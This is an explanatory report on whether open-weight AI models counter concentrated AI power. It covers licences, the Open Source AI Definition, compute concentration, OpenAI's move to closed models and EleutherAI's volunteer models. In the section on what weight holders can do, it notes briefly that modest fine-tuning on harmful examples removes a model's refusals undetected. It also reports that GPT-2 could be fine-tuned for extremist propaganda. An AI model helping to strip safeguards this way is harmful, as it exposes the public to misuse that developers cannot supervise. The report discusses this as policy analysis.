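# Open-source AI models as a counterweight to concentrated AI development

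## What open release means and why it might limit concentration

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and most of them keep their best models on their own computers and sell access. Other developers publish their models, so anyone can download, run and alter them. People usually call these "open-source AI", although the term fits few of them exactly.

Much of the support for publishing models is political and economic. AI development is concentrated when a few organisations control what AI can do, what it earns and who may use it, which gives them a great deal of power over everyone else. Supporters of the counterweight argument say open releases reduce this concentration by spreading both the technology and the chance to check on it. Scores of businesses support open release, partly on grounds of competition, according to *Open Weights Are Good. Open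 Source Is Better* (2026), a post by the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Critics reply that publication leaves the deeper sources of control unchanged, or that it gives dangerous abilities to people whom nobody can supervise. Knowing what a developer actually publishes helps in judging between these positions.

### How developers make and run a model

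A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Large models have billions of weights, and a few have more than a trillion.

Training sets these numbers. Software shows the network a passage, compares its guess about what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the weights to make the next guess slightly better. It repeats this over an enormous body of examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour, for instance so that it follows instructions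 or refuses dangerous requests. The same report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The research institute Epoch AI, in its running estimates *Trends in AI* (2026), puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold every year.

Training a model gives the developer a set of files containing numbers, called weights. To answer a question, a computer loads these numbers and does arithmetic with them. A single answer costs very little compared with training, but the total adds up over millions of users, and newer "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need more compute (chips and running time) for each reply. Copying the files costs almost nothing, so when a developer publishes the weights, others can get the result of the training without paying for it.

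How useful a downloaded model is depends on its size. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) studied llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers. They explain that memory is often the bottleneck, because the computer must move billions of weights from memory to the processor to produce each new piece of text. At four bits per weight, a model with seven billion weights takes up about 3.5 gigabytes, which fits in a decent laptop's memory. DeepSeek's R1, a well-known Chinese model released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights and takes up roughly 335 gigabytes at the same four bits, which is too much for any laptop.

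### What a holder of the weights can do

Most people use AI models without ever handling the weights. They use an app, or they build software that sends requests through an API, a paid connection to a model on someone else's computers. A model that outsiders can use only in these ways is called closed.

A provider that offers models through an API controls how customers use them. Lee and colleagues note that the provider chooses which models to offer, charges for every piece of text, and limits how fast a customer may send requests. The provider can also change or retire a model, which *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes as a serious problem for scientists who need to repeat an experiment. Some leading companies block users in whole countries, according to *Open-Source Large Language Models and AI Health Equity*. The provider also handles every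 request, which reduces privacy for customers such as hospitals and law firms but makes many safeguards against misuse possible, including filters, monitoring and closing abusers' accounts.

Someone who holds a model's weights can run it on their own machine, so that patient records, for example, never leave the building. Customers without such a machine can choose among several companies that host the popular open models. The holder can also keep a copy and run it again years later. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* recommends that researchers consider open-weight models partly for this reason, but warns that an exact rerun also depends on the surrounding software, the hardware and the settings. The holder can also fine-tune the model for a minority language or for medical notes. Some closed providers sell fine-tuning too, but the altered model stays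 on their computers and under their rules.

Holders of the weights can also read the activity of the model's internal units, which an ordinary API does not expose. Researchers need this access to study how the model arrives at an answer. Finally, the same freedom to retrain that lets a clinic adapt the model to its notes also lets holders remove its safeguards. A modest amount of further training on harmful examples can undo the refusals that the developer put in, and the developer has no way of noticing.

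### Degrees of openness

A model can be released at several levels of openness between fully closed and fully open. How open it is depends largely on the licence, the legal terms under which the developer publishes it. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows nearly any use, including commercial use. A restrictive licence sets conditions on who may use the model or for what.

| What the developer offers | What outsiders can do | Example |
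|---|---|---|
| API only | Send requests, and sometimes pay for fine-tuning, on the provider's terms | Claude (Anthropic) |
| Weights under a restrictive licence | Download, run and fine-tune the model within the licence's limits | Llama 4 (Meta) |
| Weights under a permissive licence | Do the same for nearly any purpose, including sale | R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Weights with training data and code | Also study how training produced the model and, with enough compute, repeat or change the process | OLMo (Ai2) |

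The ladder is a simplification, because what a developer publishes and on what terms are separate matters. BLOOM, a model from the BigScience research project, came with its data and code but under a licence that restricts some uses. The French company Mistral did roughly the reverse. *Open Source AI is a lie, but it doesn't have to be* points out that Mistral put an open-source licence on its models' weights but withheld other parts of the recipe. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, gives Nvidia's Nemotron models as the main example of a halfway case, since Nvidia publishes much of the data behind them but not all.

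Licences also restrain some users more than others, because a company with a legal department will take a restrictive clause seriously, while someone who downloads the files anonymously to commit fraud will ignore it.

### The Open Source AI Definition

In software, "open source" has had a settled meaning since the late 1990s. The developer publishes the source code, the human-readable text of the program, and lets anyone use and change it. A neural network has no direct equivalent of source code, since nobody writes its weights by hand. In 2024, the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition to specify what should count as open source AI.

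The definition asks for four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make these freedoms usable, the developer must supply what a person needs to modify the system properly: the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and "data information". This last item is an account of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

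Training data is the contested part. The Open Source Initiative's FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, divides it into four classes. A developer must share data that it may legally pass on, say where to find data that is public on the web or available from a third party (sometimes for a fee), and describe in detail data that it cannot share, such as medical records. The organisation argues that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, because privacy law rules out publishing patient files and copyright law in many places lets a developer train on material that it may not redistribute.

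In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, security technologist Bruce Schneier called the Open Source Initiative's definition "terrible". He argues that a neural network's training data is its source code, so a definition that permits secret data makes no sense. The Initiative answers that people who modify a model rarely go back to the raw data and instead train the finished weights further. Both sides have a point, and they seem to have different activities in mind. People adapting a model mostly need the weights, but the data matters a great deal to anyone trying to explain the model's behavior or build its successor.

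Most models that people call open source fail even the lenient version. While the definition was being drafted, volunteers tested it on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, T5 and two models from the LLM360 project passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or had incompatible terms. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen prominent releases it examined included the data recipe the definition requires. Developers have reasons to withhold the recipe, since it is a trade secret and a full list of sources may attract copyright claims. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a harsher view, that firms are "open-washing", or taking credit for openness while withholding what outsiders would need for real scrutiny or reuse.

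"Open-weight model" is the accurate name for a model whose weights anyone can download, whatever else its developer publishes or withholds. What else the developer publishes matters for concentration because weights alone only let other people use and adapt the model. If they also have the data and code, they can learn how to make the next one, provided they can pay for the computers.

### Where control can gather

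AI can be concentrated at the level of chips and data centres, trained models, or distribution, where products reach their users.

Hardware is the most concentrated of these. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The exact share is uncertain because the data misses some owners. A single company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

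The big owners of chips rent many of them out, so developers can use chips they don't own. But renting makes developers dependent on their suppliers, and this applies even to Anthropic, a leading closed developer. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reviewed the prospectus that Anthropic published before its share sale. Compute was the company's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 against revenue of $11.6 billion. Its main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all compete with it, have invested in it and buy its products. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first.

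Distribution is harder to measure. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan reports that three providers account for about 88% of American enterprises' API use in live products. He works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models, so he has an interest in the matter. The figure also leaves out models that companies run on their own machines, which probably include many open ones.

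Publishing weights directly affects only the middle level, because it supplies a trained model but no chips or customers. *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* makes this criticism most strongly, arguing that talk of openness often overlooks the industry's concentration and borrows expectations from free software that do not carry over to AI. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) explains that open-source software works because nearly anyone who uses a program can also change it and pass on the new version. By contrast, most would-be contributors to large models lack the capital, compute and data to take part in development at all.

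Open release may still affect the other levels indirectly, and llama.cpp is a useful test case. Georgi Gerganov wrote it in March 2023 so that Meta's LLaMA model could run on everyday processors instead of costly Nvidia hardware. It worked, and many people now run models without a cloud company. But Lee and colleagues examined 7,681 accepted contributions to its code and found that the share from unaffiliated individuals fell from roughly 65% in the early quarters to about 30% by 2026. Code for Nvidia's chips attracted nearly twice as many contributions as code for Apple's, which came second. In February 2026 the founding team joined Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for downloading models. Lee and colleagues conclude that control moved to hardware makers and to the distributor. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because counts of code changes measure engineering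 effort rather than market power, and anyone may still copy and modify llama.cpp. The evidence does suggest that a published model can reduce one kind of dependence while others develop.

### The counterweight argument

Supporters of open release make three separate claims, and each has premises that could fail.

One way open release might limit concentration is by letting rivals enter the market without training a model from scratch. If pre-training costs hundreds of millions of dollars, very few firms can afford to compete, but published weights let a newcomer skip that stage and spend its money on what it adds. For this to work, the published model must be good enough that products built on it will sell, the licence must allow commercial use, and the remaining work must be cheap. The last condition seems likely to hold, since Bengio and colleagues cite a reported cost of about $10,000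 for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on the outputs of the company's stronger R1 model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, list lower barriers to entry and "market deconcentration" among the main benefits of open weights, though Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, publishes open-weight models itself. However, a firm that adapts another developer's model competes in applications and relies on that developer for the next model. *If open source is to win, it must go public* adds that companies with many users collect feedback that they train on and do not share, which gives them an advantage that grows over time.

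Supporters also claim that customers' ability to leave a supplier limits the prices and terms it can impose. Few customers need to leave, because a believable threat is enough. This requires that an open model can do the customer's particular job, that switching is not too expensive, and that the customer can run the model or find competing hosts for it. There are signs that customers do switch. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence from one marketplace where the shares of open and closed models shift with their relative price and ability, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that some American firms have moved work to cheaper Chinese models. The threat is weakest for customers who need abilities that only the best closed models have, and they may be the ones who pay most.

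The last argument for open release is that outsiders can examine a model without its maker's permission. Tse and colleagues describe auditors who compare a developer's statements with what the model does, and security testers who attack it with the tools a criminal would use. This helps only if enough outsiders have the skill and compute, and if somebody acts on what they find. The weights also reveal only part of what matters. The Open Source Initiative argues that auditors cannot tell when a bias entered a model without its training code and intermediate versions. Ai2 published the training data and intermediate versions of OLMo, which let researchers insert new facts into the data and watch the model memorise or forget them. A more serious limit is that outsiders have the right to inspect only open models. Some findings carry over to closed models of similar design, but if the most powerful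 systems stay closed, outsiders will know less about them than about less important ones.

The claims depend on different conditions, so one can hold where another fails. New entrants need a licence that allows business use. A customer who wants to leave needs a capable model and a choice of hosts, but may not care about training data. Data and code help inspection most, even under a licence that forbids commercial use. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, draws a warning from the history of software, where a movement that set out to free computer users ended up freeing developers instead. He argues that backers of open weights likewise share a method but want different things from it.

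Sceptics have three main doubts about the argument as a whole. Running a large model still takes scarce compute, so power may end up with whoever owns the chips. Open release also depends on a sponsor that pays for training and can stop publishing models when its interests change. Finally, nobody can recall a model once it is released, so any harm it enables beyond what existing tools already allow is permanent.

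## OpenAI, from a promise to share its research to closed products

OpenAI is the best-known organization to have supported open AI research and then changed its mind. It started in December 2015 as a non-profit that meant to share its work so that no single company would control advanced AI. Less than eight years later, it refused to disclose even the size of its main model. Litigation has since made many of the founders' emails public, so outsiders can compare the founders' public promises with what they told each other.

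### The founding case

OpenAI's co-chairs were Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest because it was a non-profit with no need to earn a return. It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Musk, Altman, Amazon's cloud business and other donors committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. Much of the money never came, and by 2021 the non-profit had received about $133 million.

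OpenAI promised less in the announcement than many people remember. It said researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish papers, blog posts and code, and that it would share its patents, if it had any, but it did not promise to release finished models. The certificate of incorporation gave it even more discretion, stating only that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

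The founders went further in interviews. P2P Foundation's *Open AI* quotes a launch-day article by the journalist Steven Levy, who understood OpenAI to have vowed to make its results public and its patents royalty-free. Altman told him that everyone would be able to use whatever OpenAI built, instead of only, say, Google. Musk argued that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group held the power alone. When Levy asked whether this would also help a "Dr. Evil", Altman replied that most people are good and that many AIs in many hands would restrain the occasional bad actor. Musk said the founders had debated the point quite a bit.

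This is an early form of the counterweight argument, with a claim about safety added. The argument works only if many people hold systems of similar strength at the same time, and if defenders with AI can stop attackers with AI or repair the damage they do.

### Alexander and Bostrom on the risks of openness

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied within a week in *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015). He began with H. G. Wells, who in 1914 imagined atomic bombs that a man could carry in a handbag. Alexander then imagined that the elites of the 1910s and 1920s had foreseen such weapons, feared that one power would monopolise them, and decided to make the technology available to everybody. Few people today would call that a safeguard. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because AI has many peaceful uses and a bomb has almost none, but Alexander's main argument does not depend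 on it.

That argument depends on how fast AI will pass from below human ability to far above it, and on how hard such a system will be to control. If progress is slow and control is easy, openness does what Musk and Altman hoped and keeps anyone from using sole possession of an AI to dominate everyone else. If progress is fast and control is hard, careless developers are a greater danger than malicious ones. A careful team wants to check its system before running it at full power, but when the designs are public, someone less patient can take them and run the system first. The most careless developer then determines how fast everyone else moves. Alexander thought fast progress and difficult control were the more likely combination.

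Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, analysed the same worry more fully in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016). The paper considers separately the effects of sharing source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, information about developers' capabilities, and their goals. Bostrom expected more openness to be mostly good for society in the short run, but he worried about the period when very advanced AI arrives. Developers must then solve what he called the control problem, getting an AI to do what its designers intend. Society must also solve a political problem, getting the people who command such systems to use them for the common good. Openness may ease the political problem by making the technology harder to monopolise, but it may worsen the control problem by tightening the race between developers.

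In this argument, testing for safety takes time, and safer designs may run slower or do less. A developer with a long lead can accept these losses and still finish first. Suppose it is twelve months ahead and its safety work takes six. If it publishes its code and methods, rivals don't have to rediscover them, and its lead might shrink to two months. The same six months of safety work would then let a rival that skipped it finish first. Publication also helps more competitors catch up, and a single reckless one can force the others to hurry. In the worst case, no developer can win while using any safety method that takes time or reduces performance.

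Bostrom had earlier built a small mathematical model of such a race with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team's score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. Δ is the leader's advantage in capability over the runner-up, and *e* is the hostility between teams, from 0 if they do not mind who wins to 1 if each thinks a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. If the leader took any more care, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking.

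With bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader therefore accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If the rivals are half as hostile, the same lead allows twice as much safety, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. Sharing technology pushes the lead (Δ) towards zero, which leaves the leader less room for safety.

The model assumes a race with one finish line and a winner who takes everything, but AI companies have so far released one system after another, with several firms close together. A lead may matter less in that kind of contest. The argument for secrecy also holds only if the leader spends its lead on safety. If a closed developer uses its head start to win customers instead, AI development becomes more concentrated without becoming more cautious.

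Bostrom thought that openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals was probably good on any view. He argued that the value of other kinds of openness depends largely on whose welfare counts. People alive today gain if advanced AI arrives sooner, even at some added risk, while someone who gives equal weight to all future generations would accept a delay to make the outcome safer.

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement about openness both inside and outside the AI safety field, and considered the fear of concentrated power over artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work) justified. Alexander's blog has since given more space to the benefits of openness. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a much later post on Astral Codex Ten, describes open weights as the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, but gives as a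 drawback that nobody can then stop criminals from using it.

### Doubts inside OpenAI

OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, largely agreed with Alexander. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, he wrote to Musk, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman about a message that linked to Alexander's essay. OpenAI published the email in March 2024, days after Musk sued the company, and Willison (2024) quoted the main passage on his blog.

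Sutskever considered a "hard takeoff", in which AI quickly improves from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He argued that if this happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware". He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in its name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

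The email is good evidence that, before OpenAI had a product or an investor to protect, its leaders already expected it to become closed for safety reasons. It is also rather damaging, because the founders had just told the public that everything would be available to everyone. In private, Sutskever described full openness partly as a way to attract staff. The email's meaning is hard to mistake, even though OpenAI chose which messages to release and did so to answer a lawsuit.

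OpenAI made part of this thinking public in an early mission statement, from when it had 60 full-time staff. It said it would "not keep information private for private benefit", but in the long term it expected to create formal processes for keeping technology private when there were safety concerns. Later decisions can be judged against this statement, which allows secrecy for safety but not for profit.

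By 2017 the founders were writing to each other mostly about money. They had concluded that AGI would take far more compute than they had planned. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing that year, about a quarter of its costs, while DeepMind, the London laboratory Google had bought in 2014, spent $442 million in total. The founders discussed creating a for-profit company. Musk wanted either to control it or to merge OpenAI into Tesla, but the others refused. He left the board in February 2018.

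Shortly before leaving, Musk forwarded his colleagues a message whose writer argued that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete seriously with Google. The writer added that continuing to do research in the open might make matters worse by helping Google "for free", because Google could easily copy any advance and apply it at a much larger scale. Musk told his colleagues he agreed. This argument goes further than the usual doubt that power stays with whoever owns the chips, because it implies that open research can strengthen the firm it was supposed to balance.

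### The Charter and the staged release of GPT-2

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It said that it published most of its research at the time but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns, while sharing more of its work on safety, policy and standards. It also expected to need substantial resources. The Charter turned the private view of January 2016 into official policy. OpenAI still had a duty to share the benefits of AI but, in a change from its 2015 announcement, could now choose whether to share the technology.

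OpenAI first acted on the new policy with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights trained on text from about eight million web pages. On 14 February 2019 it published a paper on the model but withheld the full weights, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse and spam. It released a much smaller version at once and larger ones in stages, so that researchers could study each before the next came out. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions on a ten-point scale.

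| Release in 2019 | Weights in the model | Credibility of its text (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not rated |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

One reason OpenAI gave for releasing the full GPT-2 was that the step from 774 million weights to 1.5 billion added little. In November it also reported that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda, as researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised text from the largest version about 95% of the time, but the company considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse so far.

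Critics had accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and the lack of misuse seemed to prove them right. Supporters of the experiment could answer that the delay had done little harm and had given time to build detectors. The outcome alone can't settle the dispute, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. OpenAI also didn't fully control how long the delay could last. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full-size model, built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. As Bostrom's reasoning implies, a developer that holds back its weights gains only as much time as its lead allows, and OpenAI's lead over a $50,000 effort was about six months.

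### Investors, Microsoft and the API

In March 2019, less than a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company controlled by the non-profit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI said it would need to spend billions of dollars on compute and staff, more than it could raise from donations. The cap was so high that it would take effect only if OpenAI became one of the most successful investments in history.

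Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud supplier. According to Fortune (2025), the partnership gave Microsoft extensive rights over OpenAI's work in exchange for costly computing power. OpenAI said at the time that building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs but would change its focus, so it would instead license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner.

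OpenAI had a product within a year. It described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, in a detailed paper in May 2020 and began offering access through an API in June, but it did not release the weights. OpenAI gave three reasons. First, selling access would help pay for its research. Second, few organisations could run such a large model, so an API would serve small businesses better than a download. Third, OpenAI could respond to misuse of an API, whereas it could never withdraw a published model. The last two reasons have merit, but the second explains only why a small business might prefer an API, not why OpenAI had to withhold the weights from everyone else.

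In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft. Other customers could still send requests through the API, but only Microsoft received the model itself. The exclusive license is hard to reconcile with either the founding announcement or a policy based purely on safety. Musk wrote publicly that the deal seemed "the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Volunteers who called themselves EleutherAI had already begun trying to build a model like GPT-3 that anyone could download.

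OpenAI stopped explaining how it built its models when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its technical report gave test scores and discussed risks, but left out the model's size, training data, hardware and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Sutskever told the technology site The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly, because it made no sense to publish something that would one day be so powerful. He also said that, for the moment, competition was a more pressing reason for secrecy than safety.

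### The public benefit corporation

The cap on profits eventually made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed removing the cap and ending the non-profit's control of the company. Former employees objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, examined the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in charge.

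OpenAI completed its conversion on 28 October 2025 and is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit firm that must advance a stated mission and consider the interests of people other than its shareholders. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. All shareholders now own ordinary stock with no cap on returns. The Foundation started with 26%, Microsoft with about 27%, and employees and other investors with 47%. Excluding recent funding rounds, Microsoft's share was 32.5%, according to OpenAI. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

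New investment has since reduced these shares. Microsoft reported a stake of about 25% in its annual report for the year to June 2026. The latest figures in circulation are 23.3% for Microsoft, 22.5% for the Foundation and 54.2% for everyone else.

It is fair to question how independent the Foundation's control is, because at the conversion every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI promised to move one more director off the company's board within a year. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), who chaired both boards, wrote that the Foundation would begin with $25 billion of grants for health and for protection against AI risks. His announcement mentions open-sourcing once, for health datasets. Under this arrangement, the public is to receive philanthropy and products paid for by the company's success, rather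 than the research and code offered in the 2015 announcement.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Openness was a main issue in Musk's first lawsuit, which he filed in a California state court in February 2024. He said the founders had agreed that OpenAI would be a non-profit and would publish its technology unless safety considerations weighed against doing so. He later withdrew that case, and in August 2024 he sued in federal court. At trial in April and May 2026, his case rested on claims that OpenAI and its leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves.

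AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk, who had put in $38 million, accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a money-making business behind his back. He asked for damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm and for Altman to leave the board. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised it would stay a non-profit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he could not have sole control. According to The Decoder (2026), OpenAI's lawyers also told the court that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations and that the company had to restructure to afford to compete with DeepMind.

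The nine jurors decided on 18 May that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jury took less than two hours and answered only the first question on the verdict form. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that the jurors therefore did not consider whether Microsoft had assisted in a breach, or whether Musk had weakened his own case by trying to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business. Musk said he would appeal.

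The trial therefore did not settle whether the founders promised to remain a non-profit. It also did not settle any question about publishing, because the claims before the jury concerned charitable money and personal gain. Even if Musk had won, OpenAI would not have had to release any weights.

Altman's testimony showed how the founding argument had shifted. He told the jury that he had resisted Musk's attempts to take over because OpenAI was started partly out of the founders' belief that AGI could not be under any one person's control. In 2015 the proposed safeguard against such control was to give the technology to everyone, but by 2026 it was the makeup of the board.

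### Safety and the cost of compute as explanations

OpenAI has always had two explanations for closing, and it would be too cynical to dismiss safety as an excuse invented after it took investment. Sutskever made the safety case in January 2016, when OpenAI had nothing to sell. OpenAI repeated it in its early mission statement and its Charter, before Microsoft invested. It also held back GPT-2 when it had no plan to sell access to it, and released the whole model after no evidence of harm appeared.

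Safety explains OpenAI's next decisions less well. In November 2019 OpenAI found no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused, and seven months later it withheld GPT-3. This is defensible, since GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many weights and wrote much better text. But the new deal with Microsoft and the need for revenue are a simpler explanation for the timing, and OpenAI put revenue first among its reasons. Safety also doesn't explain why OpenAI made Microsoft's licence exclusive. By the time of GPT-4, Sutskever was openly ranking competition above safety as a reason for not sharing.

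Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument could still defend OpenAI's silence about how it trained GPT-4, because the details would help rivals catch up, and a smaller lead leaves less time for caution. OpenAI did spend about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before release, as a leader should under Bostrom's argument. During those months, however, it also launched ChatGPT, whose success pushed competitors to hurry. Secrecy probably did allow some caution, but OpenAI's commercial strategy undid a good part of that benefit.

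The cost of compute is the better explanation for most of what OpenAI did from 2019 onwards, but it explains the withholding of weights only indirectly. High costs mean that a developer needs investors, who want it to sell something others cannot copy. If OpenAI published a model's weights, a company with cheaper chips could host the same model and undercut it. OpenAI still publishes weights when it suits its strategy, as it did with the gpt-oss models in August 2025, but it withholds those of its strongest models.

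OpenAI arguably succeeded as a counterweight to Google, because it became a rival that Google has to take seriously. It did so by raising money and guarding its models, and it came to depend heavily on Microsoft. By June 2026, Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of the $13.0 billion it committed to OpenAI. In the twelve months before that date, it recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI.

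## EleutherAI, volunteers who rebuilt a closed model

When OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020 but kept the weights private, a few programmers decided to build their own version. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started a group for this in July 2020 on Discord, a chat service. They first called it LibreAI and then EleutherAI, from the Greek word for liberty. Most early members were software engineers and hobbyists from outside academic AI research. EleutherAI recalled a year later that they hadn't expected to get very far, but it was the height of a pandemic and they had nothing better to do.

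OpenAI had described GPT-3's design in its paper, so the volunteers mainly lacked text to train on and chips to train with.

### The Pile

OpenAI had not published GPT-3's training data, so EleutherAI collected its own. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as 825 gibibytes (886 gigabytes) of mostly English text from 22 sources. Filtered web pages make up 18% of the mix, medical papers 14%, and a collection of books called Books3 12%. The rest includes court opinions, patents, computer code, chat logs and emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. The volunteers assembled 14 of the 22 parts themselves. They gave more weight to the sources they thought best, so one full pass through the data includes Wikipedia three times but the web pages only once.

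Gao and colleagues published the code for building the dataset and documented each part. They recorded whether the part was publicly available, whether they had followed the host's terms of service, and whether its authors had agreed to such use. They included five parts without following the terms of service or having the authors' agreement.

Large companies also used the Pile. Microsoft, which held the exclusive licence to GPT-3, worked with Nvidia and used the Pile to train a model with 530 billion weights.

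### How close the models came to GPT-3

EleutherAI originally aimed to build a full copy of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights. Leahy said in The Batch's *Language Models Want to Be Free* that the copy might be ready as early as August 2021. The group never trained that model, but released a series of smaller ones.

| Model | Released | Weights | Size relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion | 1.5% (larger version) |
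| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | 3.4% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | 11% |

About a year after the GPT-3 paper, the volunteers' GPT-J performed about as well as a similarly sized version of GPT-3, which had 6.7 billion weights. They lacked the hardware to match OpenAI's largest model.

In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) compared their biggest model, of the same name, with FairSeq, an open model with 13 billion weights, on 32 tests. GPT-NeoX-20B did better on 22, worse on four and about the same on six. They could not fully compare it with GPT-3, partly because they could not afford to run all the tests through OpenAI's API.

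A standard estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3.2 × 10²³ operations. GPT-NeoX-20B trained on about 400 billion tokens, which gives 4.8 × 10²², or 15% as much. By the end of 2022, other organisations had released larger public language models, the largest of which matched GPT-3 in size, and GPT-NeoX-20B was tied for sixth place.

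### Who supplied the compute

EleutherAI at first turned down offers of money. It trained GPT-Neo and GPT-J on chips that Google lends to researchers for free. Leahy already had access to them because of an earlier attempt to copy GPT-2. Google presumably benefits when more people learn to write software for its hardware.

For larger models, the group turned to CoreWeave, then a little-known cloud company. Stella Biderman, who later became EleutherAI's executive director, explained the deal to members in January 2021. CoreWeave would supply the chips, and in return EleutherAI would thank it "very loudly", try to make a smaller version that was easier to run, and publish the weights. No money would change hands. She added that CoreWeave was excited about "breaking Microsoft's monopoly".

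The project let CoreWeave test a new cluster, on which EleutherAI used 96 Nvidia A100 chips, and gave the company a model to offer customers. CoreWeave and Anlatan, the company behind the story-writing service NovelAI, opened a hosting service called goose.ai. Its customers could use GPT-NeoX-20B a week before anyone could download the weights.

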